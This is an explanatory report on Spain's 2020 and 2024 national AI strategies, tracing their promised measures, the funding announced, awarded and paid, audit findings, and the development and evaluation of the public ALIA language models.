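# Spain's National AI Strategies of 2020 and 2024: Promises, Money and Results

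## What the 2020 and 2024 strategies promised

Spain has published two national strategies for artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez presented the Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ENIA) on 2 December 2020, and the Council of Ministers approved its successor, the Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024 (the 2024 Strategy), on 14 May 2024. Both are programmes of public spending and action rather than laws. They cover research, training, supercomputers, aid to companies, the use of AI in government offices and the supervision of AI. Most of the money came from the European Union's post-pandemic recovery fund, which Spain spends through its Plan de Recuperación, Transformación y Resiliencia (the recovery plan).

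### From a research plan to a national strategy

In Granada on 4 March 2019, Sánchez and his science minister, Pedro Duque, presented a strategy for research, development and innovation in AI. The trade publication ESMARTCITY (2019) reported that it was a first document towards a national strategy, which eleven ministries would help write and which would be ready that same year. The national strategy was not ready until the end of 2020. The research strategy was narrower. It first covered how to organise Spain's AI research system and assess its impact, then the fields in which research should take place (Gobierno de España, 2019).

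España Digital 2025, a general digitalisation agenda with ten axes, followed in July 2020. Under its ninth axis, on AI and the data economy, Gobierno de España named a national AI strategy as the next step after the research strategy. Newsbook (2022), another trade outlet, lists four large measures under that axis: the ENIA itself, a Data Office, an advisory council on AI and a cloud strategy.

The money for the ENIA was set out separately, in Component 16 of the recovery plan. In *Componente 16. Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, the Spanish government annexed the strategy to the plan and explained that it had given AI its own component because of the subject's political importance and to make communication easier. Official documents give different dates for the ENIA. Component 16 gives 1 December 2020, a later progress report gives 9 December, and the strategy's cover gives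 November.

### The six axes of the ENIA

The Spanish government's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2020) covers 2020 to 2025 and opens with seven objectives: scientific excellence, world leadership in AI tools for the Spanish language, skilled jobs, more productive companies and public services, trust, humanist values, and AI that is inclusive and sustainable. Thirty numbered measures, grouped into six axes, support these objectives.

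Seven of the thirty measures concern research. The main one is a Spanish Network of Excellence in AI, whose member research groups would train young researchers, host visiting ones and publish their results openly. Four measures cover skills and talent, including the SpAIn Talent Hub, a programme to attract foreign academics, professionals and company research centres to Spain. Another five cover data and infrastructure. Among these, the government promised a Data Office to coordinate how public bodies store, share and handle their data. The same axis briefly lists support for a national plan for language technologies and more supercomputing capacity, both of which later grew large.

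The remaining axes concern the use of AI and its limits. The axis for companies has four measures, including NextTech, a venture capital fund with public and private money to help young technology firms grow. The axis for public administration and "national strategic missions" (fields such as health, justice and employment, where AI might improve services) has five. A typical one is GobTechLab, a laboratory that would develop new AI services for public bodies. The axis for ethics and regulation also has five, including a commitment to develop a national quality seal for AI to complement European certification.

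Some promises appear in the main text but not in the summary list of thirty measures. The government promised to approve a guide to the use of AI in the public sector, and to have GobTechLab set up a register of automated systems in public administration, with an ethical and legal evaluation of them. Both commitments are easier to check than most of the listed measures.

The Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial (SEDIA), then part of the economy ministry, drew up the ENIA and was given the job of coordinating the other ministries. National and regional ministers were to coordinate through their existing conferences. An Advisory Council on AI, composed of outside experts, would independently monitor and evaluate the strategy using criteria fixed in advance.

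### Few targets, and two counts of the measures

The ENIA gives many figures for Spain's starting point but turns none of them into targets. In 2018, for instance, 11.2% of Spanish companies above the smallest size class used big data. Between 2011 and mid-2018, AI start-ups in Spain attracted 3% of the private capital invested in such firms in the EU, compared with 13% in France and 14% in Germany. The strategy's seven objectives have no numbers attached, and its measures have no deadlines beyond the general horizon of 2025, apart from a promise to produce new versions of the strategy within two years. The government did quantify the funding, with €600 million of public investment for 2021–2023, which it thought could mobilise some €3,300 million of private investment.

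Gobierno de España did set an outcome target, but in Component 16 rather than the ENIA. Its "high-level" objective was to raise the share of Spanish companies that use AI from under 15% to 25% by 2025, in line with España Digital 2025. Component 16 also has a chapter of milestones and targets. At least part of the 2020 policy was therefore measurable, though not from the strategy alone.

Official documents give different numbers of measures for the 2020 strategy. La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez presents National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020), the launch announcement from the prime minister's office, gives thirty, as do the ENIA and Component 16. Gobierno de España's *Informe sobre los avances en la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), from May of that year, gives twenty, in the same six axes, and does not explain the lower figure.

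The 2023 report probably lists twenty measures rather than thirty because it covers only those funded by Component 16, which never covered the whole ENIA. Component 16 left out the universities and education ministries' measures, the NextTech fund, and the parts of the public administration axis that other components would pay for. The report ties its twenty measures to an initial budget of over €500 million from the recovery fund, which is roughly the size of Component 16. However, its budget table has thirteen lines, not twenty, and includes €100 million for AI in public administration, with a note that some of the money comes from other components. The government also still cites "measure 14 of the ENIA" by its 2020 number, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone formally cancelled ten measures. Thirty is therefore the better denominator, since a score out of twenty would leave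 a third of the original programme unexamined.

### Why a second strategy, and what is in it

The government's own timetable called for a new version of the ENIA around the end of 2022, but it came about a year and a half late. In the introduction to Gobierno de España's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024), the government justified the new version by pointing to a leap in computing capacity since 2020 and the rise of large foundation models, which are trained on very large amounts of data and which developers can adapt to many uses. The best-known examples are the large language models behind today's chatbots. The government also wanted to connect existing projects so that they would last.

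These reasons explain the most visible new element, ALIA, a publicly funded family of open language models in Spanish and Spain's co-official languages. The 2020 strategy gave language technology a single measure, mainly covering text collections, machine translation and conversational assistants. By 2024 the government saw language models as infrastructure on which companies would build their own products. Regulation had also advanced. EU negotiators had agreed on the European AI regulation in the second half of 2023, during Spain's presidency of the Council of the EU, and Spain had created a supervisory agency, AESIA, that August.

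The 2024 strategy also brought new money, which may have mattered as much as the technology. Casadomo (2024), a trade publication, reported a rollout over 2024 and 2025 with €1,500 million on top of the earlier €600 million, mostly from the recovery plan and its later addendum.

The 2024 Strategy has three axes, which divide into eight levers (*palancas*) and 23 initiatives.

| Axis | Lever | Initiatives | Example |
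|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capacity to develop AI | 1. Supercomputing | 3 | Supercomputing services for industry |
| | 2. Sustainable data storage | 3 | Planning of where data centres go |
| | 3. Language models and text collections | 4 | Foundation models in Spanish and the co-official languages |
| | 4. Talent | 2 | Consolidation of AI projects already under way |
| 2. Use of AI | 5. Public sector | 3 | Incubator of AI uses for the central administration |
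| | 6. Private sector, above all small and medium-sized companies | 3 | Secure infrastructure for training specialised models |
| | 7. Cybersecurity | 2 | Preparation of a cybersecurity law |
| 3. Transparent, responsible and humanistic AI | 8. Functions of AESIA | 3 | A "Think & Do Tank" on AI |

The 2024 strategy gives more weight to capacity, which accounts for half of its levers and 12 of its 23 initiatives. Research no longer has its own axis. Ethics, which the 2020 strategy addressed through a seal, observatories, a charter and discussion forums, is now largely the responsibility of one agency. But the government said the new document reinforced and accelerated the ENIA, and one initiative under the talent lever is meant to consolidate projects already in progress. The thirty measures of 2020 therefore did not lapse in May 2024, and this report still counts them. By then, political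 responsibility had moved to a new Ministry for Digital Transformation and the Civil Service, whose minister, José Luis Escrivá, signed the prologue.

### What would count as keeping the promises

The 2024 Strategy is easier to judge by results than the ENIA, mainly because it has a table of milestones, meaning results with a target date, and the funds for them. The ENIA has nothing comparable. The table makes it possible to check whether the government is late in carrying out the 2024 Strategy. An ENIA measure such as encouraging AI skills in public administration is hard to fail, because a single training course would satisfy the wording.

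Dates alone are not enough to judge whether the promises were kept, because different promises require different evidence. Some concern something to be delivered, such as a computer or a language model, others a law or a public body, and a few a change in the economy.

Deliveries are the easiest to check, provided one looks at the result rather than the paperwork. A supercomputer upgrade counts as delivered when researchers or companies can run their work on it, a language model when people can download it and see how it performs in tests, and a grant programme when the projects have finished and somebody has reported their results. Official progress reports tend to track earlier stages. In May 2023 the Spanish government sorted the ENIA's projects by administrative stage: award decided, in processing, or in development. It listed Quantum Spain, a project to build the first quantum computer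 in southern Europe, as having completed processing, which meant that the government had granted a €22 million subsidy. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), which leads the project, had not yet installed the computer.

The official state gazette shows whether laws and public bodies exist, but their existence does not always show that a strategy kept its promises. A ministerial order created the Advisory Council on AI in July 2020, almost five months before Sánchez presented the ENIA, so the council's existence cannot count as a result of the strategy. The ENIA added the promise that the council would evaluate, and the evidence for that would be published evaluations. AESIA was already nine months old when the 2024 Strategy appeared. The lever concerns the agency's functions, so the evidence has to be staff, guidance, inspections and decisions. The initiative on the cybersecurity law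 promises its *elaboración* (drafting), which a bill that never got through parliament might satisfy without changing anything for companies.

Economic change is much harder to establish. It requires statistics from before and after the strategy, with the same definition and the same group of companies, and some reason to think that the strategy made the difference. The 25% target for companies only partly meets these conditions. Spain's national statistics institute, INE, surveys companies on their use of AI, but the baseline of "under 15%" is imprecise, and many firms would have adopted AI once capable chatbots arrived, whatever the government did. Comparing Spain with other EU countries, or companies that received aid with similar ones that did not, would give better evidence of the strategy's effect than the Spanish percentage alone.

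The employment forecasts in Component 16 are an even weaker benchmark. The Spanish government expected its investment to require the creation or preservation of an average of 15,986 jobs a year in 2021–2023, with 29,000 in 2021 alone. These figures rest on the assumption that every public euro would bring in three private ones, which turns roughly €300 million of planned public money for 2021 into €1,198 million of total investment. Testing the forecast would require knowing how much companies actually invested and how many of the jobs would have existed anyway. Estimating total investment afterwards by multiplying public spending by four would only repeat the assumption.

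## How much money there was and what became of it

The Spanish government announces public money for AI in a plan, then awards it to a university, a company or a region, and later pays it out. Official totals tend to mix money at these three stages. Checking a headline figure therefore requires breaking it into programmes and finding out which stage each had reached.

### The €600 million of the ENIA

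The ENIA announced €600 million of public investment for 2021–2023. The 2024 Strategy breaks down "budget execution" in AI up to April 2024, which also totals €600 million, so the government appears to have kept its promise almost exactly. The May 2023 progress report lists thirteen budget lines, totalling €644 million, and the administrative stage of each. For comparison, the last column below shows the amounts the government reported eleven months later.

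| Programme | May 2023 (€ million) | Stage in May 2023 | April 2024 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional technology networks (RETECH) | 125 | In process | 317, including innovation procurement |
| AI projects in companies | 105 | Awarded | 105 |
| Research missions | 50 | Awarded | 50 |
| Research networks | 32 | In process | 32 |
| University chairs | 17.4 | 1.4 awarded, 16 in process | 25.8 |
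| Language technology | 66.6 | Partly awarded | 23.85 |
| Quantum Spain | 22 | Awarded | 22 |
| Spain Talent Hub and training | 48 | In process | 18 |
| Green algorithms | 3.7 | In process | 3.24 |
| Ethics and regulation | 4.3 | In process | 3.3 |
| Spain Neurotech, a research centre | 70 | In process | Not listed |
| AI in public administration | 100 | In development | Not listed |
| Total | 644 | | 600 |

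"Execution" here means, at most, that the government had awarded the money. The €105 million for companies was the value of 217 projects approved by May 2023. The figure was the same in April 2024, whereas one would expect a running count of payments to have changed. The €50 million for research missions is the budget of a call that the government decided in 2021, for projects lasting four or five years. Some recipients may have received advances, but the breakdown doesn't list payments. The call for research networks had not reached the award stage in May 2023, so its €32 million may have been only planned. At that date the government had fully awarded only €178.4 million, or 28% of the total on its list, plus an unspecified part of the language money.

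The total stayed near €600 million partly because the mix of items in it changed. It no longer included the neurotechnology centre and AI in public administration, together worth €170 million, and language technology shrank by almost €43 million. RETECH, under which regional governments run joint technology projects, grew by €192 million and now makes up more than half of the total.

In 2023 the government said RETECH had 13 projects worth €260 million, but considered only €125 million of that directly related to AI. The later figure of €317 million also includes innovation procurement by INCIBE, the national cybersecurity institute, and the government no longer separated AI from the rest. Counting only the original €125 million would cut the April 2024 total by almost a third, to about €408 million. That is probably too strict, since some of the added projects do use AI.

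The government also divided the €600 million by subject. Cloud computing, big data and software received €84 million, and cybersecurity received €78.6 million. Health had the most projects, 106, but received less than either, at €63.7 million. The public sector received €13.4 million.

Component 16, the ENIA's chapter in the recovery plan, had a smaller budget. In September 2023, the Spanish government's revision set it at €540 million, with €500 million for 2021–2023 and €40 million for 2024–2026. More than half was due in 2021. The timetable for the extra €40 million lists only quantum technology.

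### Adding up the 2024 Strategy

The trade press reported that the 2024 Strategy came with €1,500 million of additional money. The strategy's table of milestones lists funds for 2024–2025 but gives no total. The same €300 million from the EU's regional development fund (FEDER) appears under both talent and aid to companies, with a note that the two initiatives share it. Counting it twice brings the total to more than €1,900 million.

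| Lever | What the money is for | € million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More capacity for MareNostrum 5 | 55–90 | Component 16 |
| 1 | Other supercomputing services | 5 | Component 16 |
| 3 | Four ALIA lines (3.4 + 2.2 + 3 + 1.5) | 10.1 | Component 16 |
| 4 | Scholarships and training | 150 | Component 19 |
| 4 | "Excellent AI" research call | 10 | Component 16 |
| 4 and 6 | Continuation of AI projects, support for start-ups | 300 | FEDER |
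| 5 | AI laboratory for the central administration | 21 | Component 13 |
| 6 | Kit Digital, vouchers for digital tools | Up to 350 | Component 13 |
| 6 | Kit Consulting, vouchers for advice | Up to 300 | Component 13 |
| 6 | Next Tech, venture capital | 400 | Next Tech fund |
| | Total | 1,601–1,636 | |

Nearly two thirds of this, €1,050 million, is support for small firms and venture capital. ALIA, the strategy's most visible project, has four lines, which cover text collections, models and evaluation. Together they make up well under 1% of the total, although the models also depend on computers funded under other lines. The table gives no amounts for data centres, cybersecurity or AESIA, although the national accounts for 2023 included a start-up budget of about €5 million for AESIA.

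Several of the larger amounts are upper limits. The government listed the €650 million for the two voucher schemes as a maximum, and how much of it goes to AI depends on what small firms apply for. The supercomputer budget is a range, with the upper figure more than 60% above the lower.

Much of the money also came from programmes that already existed. The government had already promised the Next Tech fund in the ENIA. Kit Digital had a budget of €3,067 million and a first spending target for the end of 2022, according to the list of targets in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026). The largest scholarship programme, worth €120 million, started in April 2024, a month before ministers approved the strategy. It covers robotics, biotechnology and cybersecurity as well as AI. Without the company vouchers, the venture capital and the regional funds, about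 €250–290 million remains, and those scholarships make up a large part of that.

Component 16's budget is hard to reconcile with this table. The component was supposed to pay for €80–115 million of the lines above, but its budget for 2024–2026 was €40 million, which the government had earmarked for quantum technology. Unless the component grew again, the government must have intended to reuse money planned for earlier years. One possible source is the €70 million for the neurotechnology centre, which is missing from the April 2024 list. If so, part of the "new" money of 2024 was unused ENIA money.

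### Research grants and talent

Lever 4 of the 2024 Strategy mostly continues the ENIA's work on research and training, where results at the award stage were mixed. The government planned 10 to 15 university chairs in AI under Component 16, and by April 2024 it was funding 23. Each chair is funded for three years and must then support itself, and applicants had to explain how they would do this. Whether the chairs last will only become clear after the grants run out.

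The government planned a single call of around €100 million for research missions in 2021 and awarded half that. The grants went to five consortia, made up of 78 companies and research bodies, for work on farming, energy and health. The planned multidisciplinary AI institute, with some 250 researchers, became the Spain Neurotech project. In its 2023 summary, the government advertised the project as a €200 million investment, but that sum covers the centre's first fifteen years, and the public partners were still setting up its consortium at the time.

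The research networks had the tightest schedule. Component 16 provided for grants of two to four years and ruled out any funding beyond the life of the recovery fund. Since countries had to complete their recovery plans by 31 August 2026, even a two-year grant had to start by August 2024. The government cancelled an AI research call in 2024 and replaced it in 2025. The state research agency (Agencia Estatal de Investigación) runs the replacement under the state research plan for 2024–2027. According to its guidance for applicants, *Instrucciones sobre las posibles acciones a realizar*, the agency has published a provisional list of projects to fund and applications to reject, but has not yet made the awards.

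The new money under lever 4 included €30 million for training specifically in AI and €10 million for the "Excellent AI" call, through which public research centres would turn applied research into products. The €300 million from the regional fund was meant to keep existing projects running once the recovery money ended. That makes it important for the long-term value of the ENIA grants, but its only milestone, a network of AI initiatives in different sectors by the end of 2025, could be met even if none of the projects survived.

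### The recovery fund and its deadline

Under the recovery fund, the EU pays Spain when Spain meets agreed milestones, and Spain pays the recipients separately, so a transfer from Brussels does not prove that a laboratory or company has received its grant. The European Commission accepted 60 of 61 milestones and targets in its assessment of Spain's fourth payment request, from December 2023, and 69 of 71 in its assessment of the fifth. These results cover the whole recovery plan, from housing to railways, so they do not show how well Component 16 performed.

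In January 2026 EU governments approved changes that Spain had requested to the plan, affecting 162 measures (*Council Implementing Decision amending the Implementing Decision of 13 July 2021*, 2026). Spain had explained that some measures could no longer be fully achieved because of lack of demand. Among them were the Next Tech fund and the "digital professionals" investment, which pays for the scholarships and training in lever 4. In May 2026 the European Commission proposed a further revision that would cut the aid for company digitalisation, the measure that contains Kit Digital. Spain again gave lack of demand as the reason.

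Together these three measures supplied €900 million of the 2024 Strategy's funding, more than half of the total. If Kit Consulting falls under the same measure as Kit Digital, which seems likely, the figure rises to €1,200 million, or about three quarters. The AI programmes may not have lost that much, because the measures are far larger than the AI strategy's share of them and the cuts may have fallen mainly on other spending. But Spain did struggle to find takers for the lines that made up most of the 2024 total.

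Both revisions also changed Component 16. Spain said it made the January changes because there were better ways to achieve the original aim, and the May changes to reduce paperwork. The January revision also used money freed elsewhere in the plan to add an investment to the component. Spain would make voluntary contributions to EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, for quantum technology and for "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for AI. Some of the recovery money therefore moved towards AI at the last moment, for a purpose outside the 23 initiatives of 2024.

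The deadline of 31 August 2026 gave Spain an incentive to make transfers of this sort. Under the Commission's proposal, for example, Spain would move €1,229 million from the company aid to ICO, the state-owned bank, to increase its capital. Spain would prove the transfer with a certificate, and the bank could lend or invest the money later. Similarly, for the rest of the company aid, Spain had to transfer €2,841 million to Red.es, a public agency for digital programmes, which then had to publish its awards or sign financing agreements. Spain can meet both targets in full before all the companies have received their money.

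Some projects under the AI strategy started very late. On 18 May 2026, fifteen weeks before the deadline, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center signed an agreement with partner organisations to develop businesses in language technology, according to the *Resolución de 18 de mayo de 2026* (2026) in the official state gazette (BOE). This left little time for work that depends on recovery money.

On the day of the deadline, the digital minister said that the national strategy, "launched in 2020 and reinforced in 2024", had more than €1,500 million in funding (Gobierno de España, 2026). The announced amounts for the two strategies total about €2,100 million, so either the minister was counting only the second strategy, despite the wording, or some €600 million was left out. "Funding" can mean money announced, awarded or paid, so the statement does not show how much reached recipients.

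### What the auditors examined

*Informe de fiscalización del Programa 467G* (2024), by Spain's court of auditors, the Tribunal de Cuentas, examines a budget programme for digital research and public administration over 2015–2022. The programme started with €1,149.6 million in credits, of which the administration used €498 million, or 43%. The auditors counted money as used once the administration had formally recognised that it owed a payment, which happens after the money is awarded but before it is transferred. SEDIA, the state secretariat that coordinated the ENIA, and its predecessors used only 21% of their share.

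Neither percentage measures how much of the ENIA was carried out, because the recovery plan's AI grants ran through other budget programmes and the most recent call for company grants in programme 467G dates from 2019, before the strategy existed. Most of the unused money was for loans to companies. Governments budgeted €67.6 million a year for these loans but lent nothing from 2019 to 2022, and SEDIA could not adequately explain why.

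The audit overlaps with the ENIA in two places. The first is the €15 million a year that the state contributed to Red.es for AI innovation in 2021 and 2022. The state transferred the full amount, but this shows only that the money reached the agency. The second is the Data Office, which the government had promised in the ENIA. SEDIA did not measure the office's work or whether it met its objectives.

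The auditors' findings on how SEDIA managed grants are more relevant to the ENIA. SEDIA did not track how many funded projects succeeded, whether the companies survived or why so many had to return money. Outside bodies and firms did almost all the processing. In 2020 and 2021, officials were mainly checking the accounts of projects awarded grants in 2015 and 2016. If the ENIA grants move at that pace, checks on the 2021 and 2022 awards will fall largely in 2026 and 2027, so it would be premature to treat those grants as successfully spent.

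A year after the audit, a joint committee of both chambers of parliament endorsed the auditors' conclusions in BOE's *Resolución de 7 de octubre de 2025* (2025). It asked the government to give the programme concrete objectives and impact indicators and to speed up research aid to companies. It told SEDIA to assess what the older company grants had achieved and to consider replacing them. It also wanted the managing bodies to rethink their reliance on outsiders for work that involves official authority.

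No government reply to the resolution is known, but SEDIA did comment on the auditors' draft. The auditors had criticized its grant software for depending on the obsolete browser Internet Explorer, and SEDIA answered that staff now used Microsoft Edge in a mode compatible with Internet Explorer.

The government promised to submit a status report on the 2024 Strategy to the Council of Ministers every year, but did not mention publishing it. Two reports should have been due by May 2026. It is unclear whether ministers received either, and no published copy has been found. The OECD noted in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a review based on a 2024 survey and interviews, that monitoring and evaluation had become more prominent in Spain's updated strategy. However, the best available public list of programmes and the stage each had reached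 is still the progress report of May 2023, which is a year older than the strategy.

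## Supercomputing and the ALIA language models

The government set aside only €10.1 million for ALIA in 2024. Outsiders can check the ALIA promise better than most, because the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) publishes the models for anyone to download. The plan for the largest models depended on an upgrade to BSC's supercomputer, MareNostrum 5.

### Why Spain trained its own models

The main argument for ALIA was that large models learn mostly from English text. Gobierno de España put the usual share of Spanish at under 5% and wanted more than 20% for ALIA, as well as more text in the co-official languages. It expected ALIA to handle the culture and regional varieties of Spanish better than existing models. The other argument was independence, and esmartcity.es (2025) linked ALIA to the technological sovereignty of Spain and Europe in its report on the launch.

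A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software changes them little by little so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers can start with random parameters and train from scratch, or take somebody else's open model and continue training it on text in their chosen language. Training from scratch gives them control over the data, the vocabulary and the licence. Continuing is much cheaper, because the model already has general knowledge, but it binds them to some of the original developers' choices.

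The government planned both to train models from scratch and to adapt existing ones, and named BLOOM, Falcon and Meta's Llama as possible starting points. BSC trained its main models from scratch, while HiTZ, the Basque language technology centre and a partner in the project, has relied on existing models. The developer xezpeleta noted in *Which language model performs best in Basque?* (2026) that HiTZ's latest family of Basque models, Latxa Qwen3 VL, builds on a Chinese model. Even light adaptation can help. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), training an English-centred base model on Basque instructions raised its average accuracy on 14 Basque tests from 48.4% to 52.9%.

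### What came out, and when

The 2024 Strategy has unusually precise promises for ALIA, though some are only in the text and not in the table of milestones.

| Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Summer 2024 | First ALIA models on 20 January 2025 |
| Instructed models, which follow requests | Last quarter of 2024 | Smaller ones by February 2025, the 40-billion model on 17 December 2025 |
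| Models of 7, 22, 40 and 70 billion parameters | No single date | 2, 7 and 40 billion; 22 and 70 billion unclear |
| Models of up to 170 billion parameters | 2025, after the MareNostrum 5 upgrade | Unclear |
| "Iberian" family: Spanish, Portuguese and co-official languages | 2025 | Unclear |
| Specialised models, such as biomedical and legal | End of 2024 | At least one biomedical model, release date unclear |
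| Public platform for evaluating models | Design by end of 2025 | Unclear |

The smaller models are called Salamandra. *Salamandra Technical Report* (Gonzalez-Agirre, Pàmies, Llop et al., 2025) describes models of 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters, which BSC trained from scratch on 35 European languages and computer code. BSC also released chat versions. The largest ALIA model, ALIA-40b, has 40.4 billion parameters. Like the Salamandra models, it has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

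Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation announced the instructed version of ALIA-40b in *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA* (2025), a year after the date planned for instructed models. BSC has since updated it several times, numbering each version by year and month. Opper, a company that sells access to models, says in *ALIA 40B Instruct 2601* that the January 2026 version follows instructions better than its predecessor. Versions 2605 and 2606 followed, along with a separate model for calling external software tools. BSC described 2606 as the latest release in the ALIA family. It still had 40 billion parameters, which suggests that no larger ALIA model had come out by June 2026.

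One of ALIA's specialised models, SINAI's *ALIA-es-biomedical-7B-Instruct*, answers medical questions in Spanish. ALIA also includes speech and translation models, according to datos.gob.es's *First AI language models available in the four official languages*.

ALIA-40b missed the 20% target for Spanish. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's (BSC) *ALIA-40b Model Card* for the base model, the training data is 39.31% English, 16.12% Spanish, 1.97% Catalan, 0.31% Galician and 0.24% Basque. Hungarian, at 4.59%, has a larger share than Catalan, Galician and Basque combined. The four languages of Spain together reach 18.6%, and only because BSC sampled documents in them twice as often as it otherwise would have. Without that, Spanish would have been below 10%.

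A language's share of the training data can also mislead, because what a model learns depends on the amount of text as well. BSC's later data mix came to 2.68 trillion tokens per pass, so Spanish supplied roughly 430 billion, about half of them repeats. A rival model's training set of 15 trillion tokens would contain 450 billion Spanish tokens even if only 3% of it were Spanish.

The body of the 2024 Strategy sets a target of 4 trillion words for the collection of text, but the milestone table gives a minimum of 4 billion. The lower figure is almost certainly a mistake, since the same document puts the existing collection at 10 trillion tokens in 36 languages. ALIA's training data has 2.68 trillion tokens, which make fewer than 2.68 trillion words, so it would miss the higher target but meet the lower one hundreds of times over.

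Much of this work also predates the 2024 Strategy. BSC collected most of the data between April 2023 and April 2024. It credits the funding to the Catalan government's Aina project and to ILENIA, a language project under the ENIA. ALIA-40b is therefore partly a result of the 2020 strategy.

### What a bigger model would need

A common rule puts the computing work of training at about 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For ALIA-40b this gives

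6 × 40.4 billion × 9.37 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

BSC used up to 2,048 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. If each sustained 400 trillion operations per second, roughly 40% of its rated peak, the training run would take about 32 days. Training a 170-billion-parameter model on the same text would require 4.2 times as much computation, or about four and a half months on the same chips.

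Developers usually train larger models on more text. If the text grew in proportion to model size, the 170-billion-parameter model would need 39 trillion tokens and nearly 18 times as much computing. Training it would occupy all 4,480 GPUs in MareNostrum 5's accelerated section for more than eight months. BSC would also have to pass its 2.68 trillion tokens through the model almost fifteen times, or find much more text.

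At an assumed €2 per GPU-hour, renting the GPUs to train ALIA-40b would cost about €3 million. Training a 170-billion-parameter model on the same text would cost about €13 million, more than ALIA's entire €10.1 million budget. Free use of a public supercomputer made the smaller model affordable, but training the larger one there would have displaced a lot of other research.

Continued training takes far less computing than training from scratch. BSC later trained ALIA-40b on another 424 billion tokens of high-quality text, which by the same rule took under 5% of the original computing. A programme with ALIA's budget could have adapted several existing models for the price of training a new one. Doing so would have meant giving up some independence, although ALIA isn't fully independent either. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, generated, translated or extended roughly three quarters of the 714,000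 conversations that BSC used to teach version 2606 to follow instructions.

### How well the models perform

Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues called Salamandra competitive with open models of similar size. BSC tested ALIA-40b on separate sets of tasks for Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. It used only material that people had written, translated or thoroughly revised, which avoids the errors of raw machine translation. The number of tasks differs by language, so a higher average score in Spanish than in Basque would not by itself show that the model is better at Spanish.

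*ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), gives more recent results on a scale from 0 to 100. BSC scored some tasks with fixed tests, some with an AI judge (OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b) and some with human raters.

| Ability | Fixed test | AI judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | – | 69.2 | 86.0 |
| Writing in CSV, a table format | 59.6 | 6.4 | – |
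| Writing in XML, a data format | 25.5 | 4.3 | – |
| Writing in JSON, a data format | 62.3 | 18.0 | – |
| Writing in YAML, a data format | 77.8 | 15.6 | – |
| Keeping track of a conversation | – | 59.3 and 79.5, on two test sets | 97.0 |
| Deciding when and how to call external tools | 79.7 | 20.5 | – |

The high scores from human evaluators are based on only 20 prompts per ability. The fixed test and the AI judge used the same material for data formats, but their scores for YAML differ by 62 points, and BSC does not explain why. BSC also gives no scores for rival models and no breakdown by language, so these results can't show whether ALIA serves Basque or Galician speakers better than a general model would, which was the main reason for building it.

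The clearest outside evaluation is *LLM performance on mathematical reasoning in Catalan language*, which compared ALIA with DeepSeek and other leading models on multiple-choice problems, in Catalan, from the Kangaroo school mathematics competition. ALIA did worse than all the others. The comparison probably dates from 2025, before the instruction-tuned ALIA-40b existed, so it probably used a base model, which is at a disadvantage in answering questions. Mathematics is also a narrow test of Catalan. But in June 2026 BSC still warned that the instruction-tuned model might fail at multi-step reasoning.

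Better tests for these languages now exist. *IberoBench* has 62 tasks covering Basque, Catalan, Galician, European Spanish and European Portuguese, and its developers tested 33 models on them. *La Leaderboard* (2025) ranks models in Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. Several of its test sets came from publicly funded language projects, so Spain has made some progress on the shortage of tests that the government described in 2024, regardless of what happened to the official evaluation platform.

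ALIA also faces stronger competition than in 2024. Noguera Martínez (2026) reported in *Ni GPT ni Claude* that the language association Softcatalà had tested 19 models in Catalan and recommended a free one that people can run at home. It is unclear whether ALIA was among the 19. At full precision, ALIA-40b needs about 81 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone, far more than an ordinary home graphics card has. For Basque, xezpeleta found that general open models such as Qwen and Gemma were improving noticeably.

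### Criticism and replies

The first complaints came on launch day. González (2025), in *The Government Unveils ALIA, Its AI That Warns 'It Is Not Safe'*, pointed out that the model was months late, carried a safety warning and did not recognise Sánchez, who had just presented it. Part of this criticism was unfair, because the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) had published a base model and warned in the documentation that it had not yet been trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers. But in *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* (2025), BSC also called ALIA-40b Europe's most advanced public multilingual foundation model and promised to widen access to AI for citizens and companies, which was bound to invite comparison with finished chatbots.

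The government has responded that ALIA is unfinished by design. María González Veracruz, the secretary of state for AI, called the project "a continuous process" when the instructed version came out. The government also invited the public to try to provoke wrong answers from the model. Participants made 29,404 attempts, on subjects such as crime, hate speech and medical advice, and proposed 1,780 better answers, Gobierno de España reported in March 2026. An error rate can't be calculated from these numbers, because participants were trying to make the model fail and did not have to write a correction each time. In BSC's own tests of version 2606, in five languages, 4.5% of attacks succeeded.

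In April 2026 González Veracruz called the Galician results a success, citing large text collections and open models, and promised more funding. Praza Pública's *O Estado garante máis fondos* (2026) put the central government's support up to then at €3.4 million, apparently for the Galician part of ALIA, and reported that she wanted the regional government to contribute too.

BSC is more cautious than the government about ALIA as a basis for companies' products. It provides version 2606 "as is", as part of an experimental scientific project, and doesn't guarantee that it suits commercial use. It also advises against using the model in critical applications without extensive testing. The model can't carry out multi-step tasks on its own. BSC has published the models, the training scripts and the data for the instruction stage, but will not release the main training corpus. Outsiders therefore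 can't reproduce the training exactly, although they can see which sources the corpus contains.

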